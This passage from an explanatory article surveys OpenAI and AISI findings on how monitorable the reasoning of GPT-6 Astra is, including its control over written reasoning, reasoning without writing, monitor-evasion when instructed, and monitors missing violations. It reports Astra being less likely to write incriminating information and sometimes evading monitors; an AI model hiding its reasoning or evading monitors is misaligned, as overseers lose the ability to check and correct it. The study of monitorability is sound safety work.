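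Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several critics accepted that Astra's reasoning might still be readable and worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on a common standard.

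OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. AISI then tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples and Sol in 48 per cent, though control weakened greatly over longer reasoning.

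AISI also measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, expressed as the time a person would need to solve it. Astra scored 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. In December, AISI put the figures at about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models it had tested before. The estimates are rough, but the jump is large in both sets.

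OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk seems mostly limited to harmful acts that need little reasoning. AISI found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, and did not test whether the model evades monitors in practice. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. Astra therefore probably misbehaves less than Sol, though it is harder to check.

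### What makes reasoning harder to read

Silver and Sutton expected AI reasoning to become harder to read as AI moved away from human data, and they were partly right about the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. But it also found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. The pretraining improvement OpenAI reported that same month therefore also makes its models harder to monitor, and staying with human text would not have prevented this.

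Pachocki gives another reason. OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, but modern agents mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other agents, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. He hopes to repair some of the damage, partly by training monitors that can examine the network's internals. Meanwhile, he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring. That limit would also slow progress, but only if companies chose to observe it.

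*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) proposes, by contrast, that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it. That could be true early in training but not for models like Astra, which have had far more of it.

Reading the reasoning doesn't always help, either. In one AISI simulation described by Exame, a newer version of Astra acting as the monitor missed 19 per cent of the records in which GPT-6 Astra committed a violation. When the monitor could also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51 per cent. Perhaps the reasoning contained innocent explanations for suspicious actions, but OpenAI didn't explain the result or say how many records it involved. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

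The most recent survey of the evidence is AISI's technical report from December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

All these results come from models that learned to write from people. An agent that had learned entirely from its own experience would have no habit of using words to mean what people mean by them, and might have no words at all. Its developers could still watch what it did, but they would need another way to learn what it was planning.
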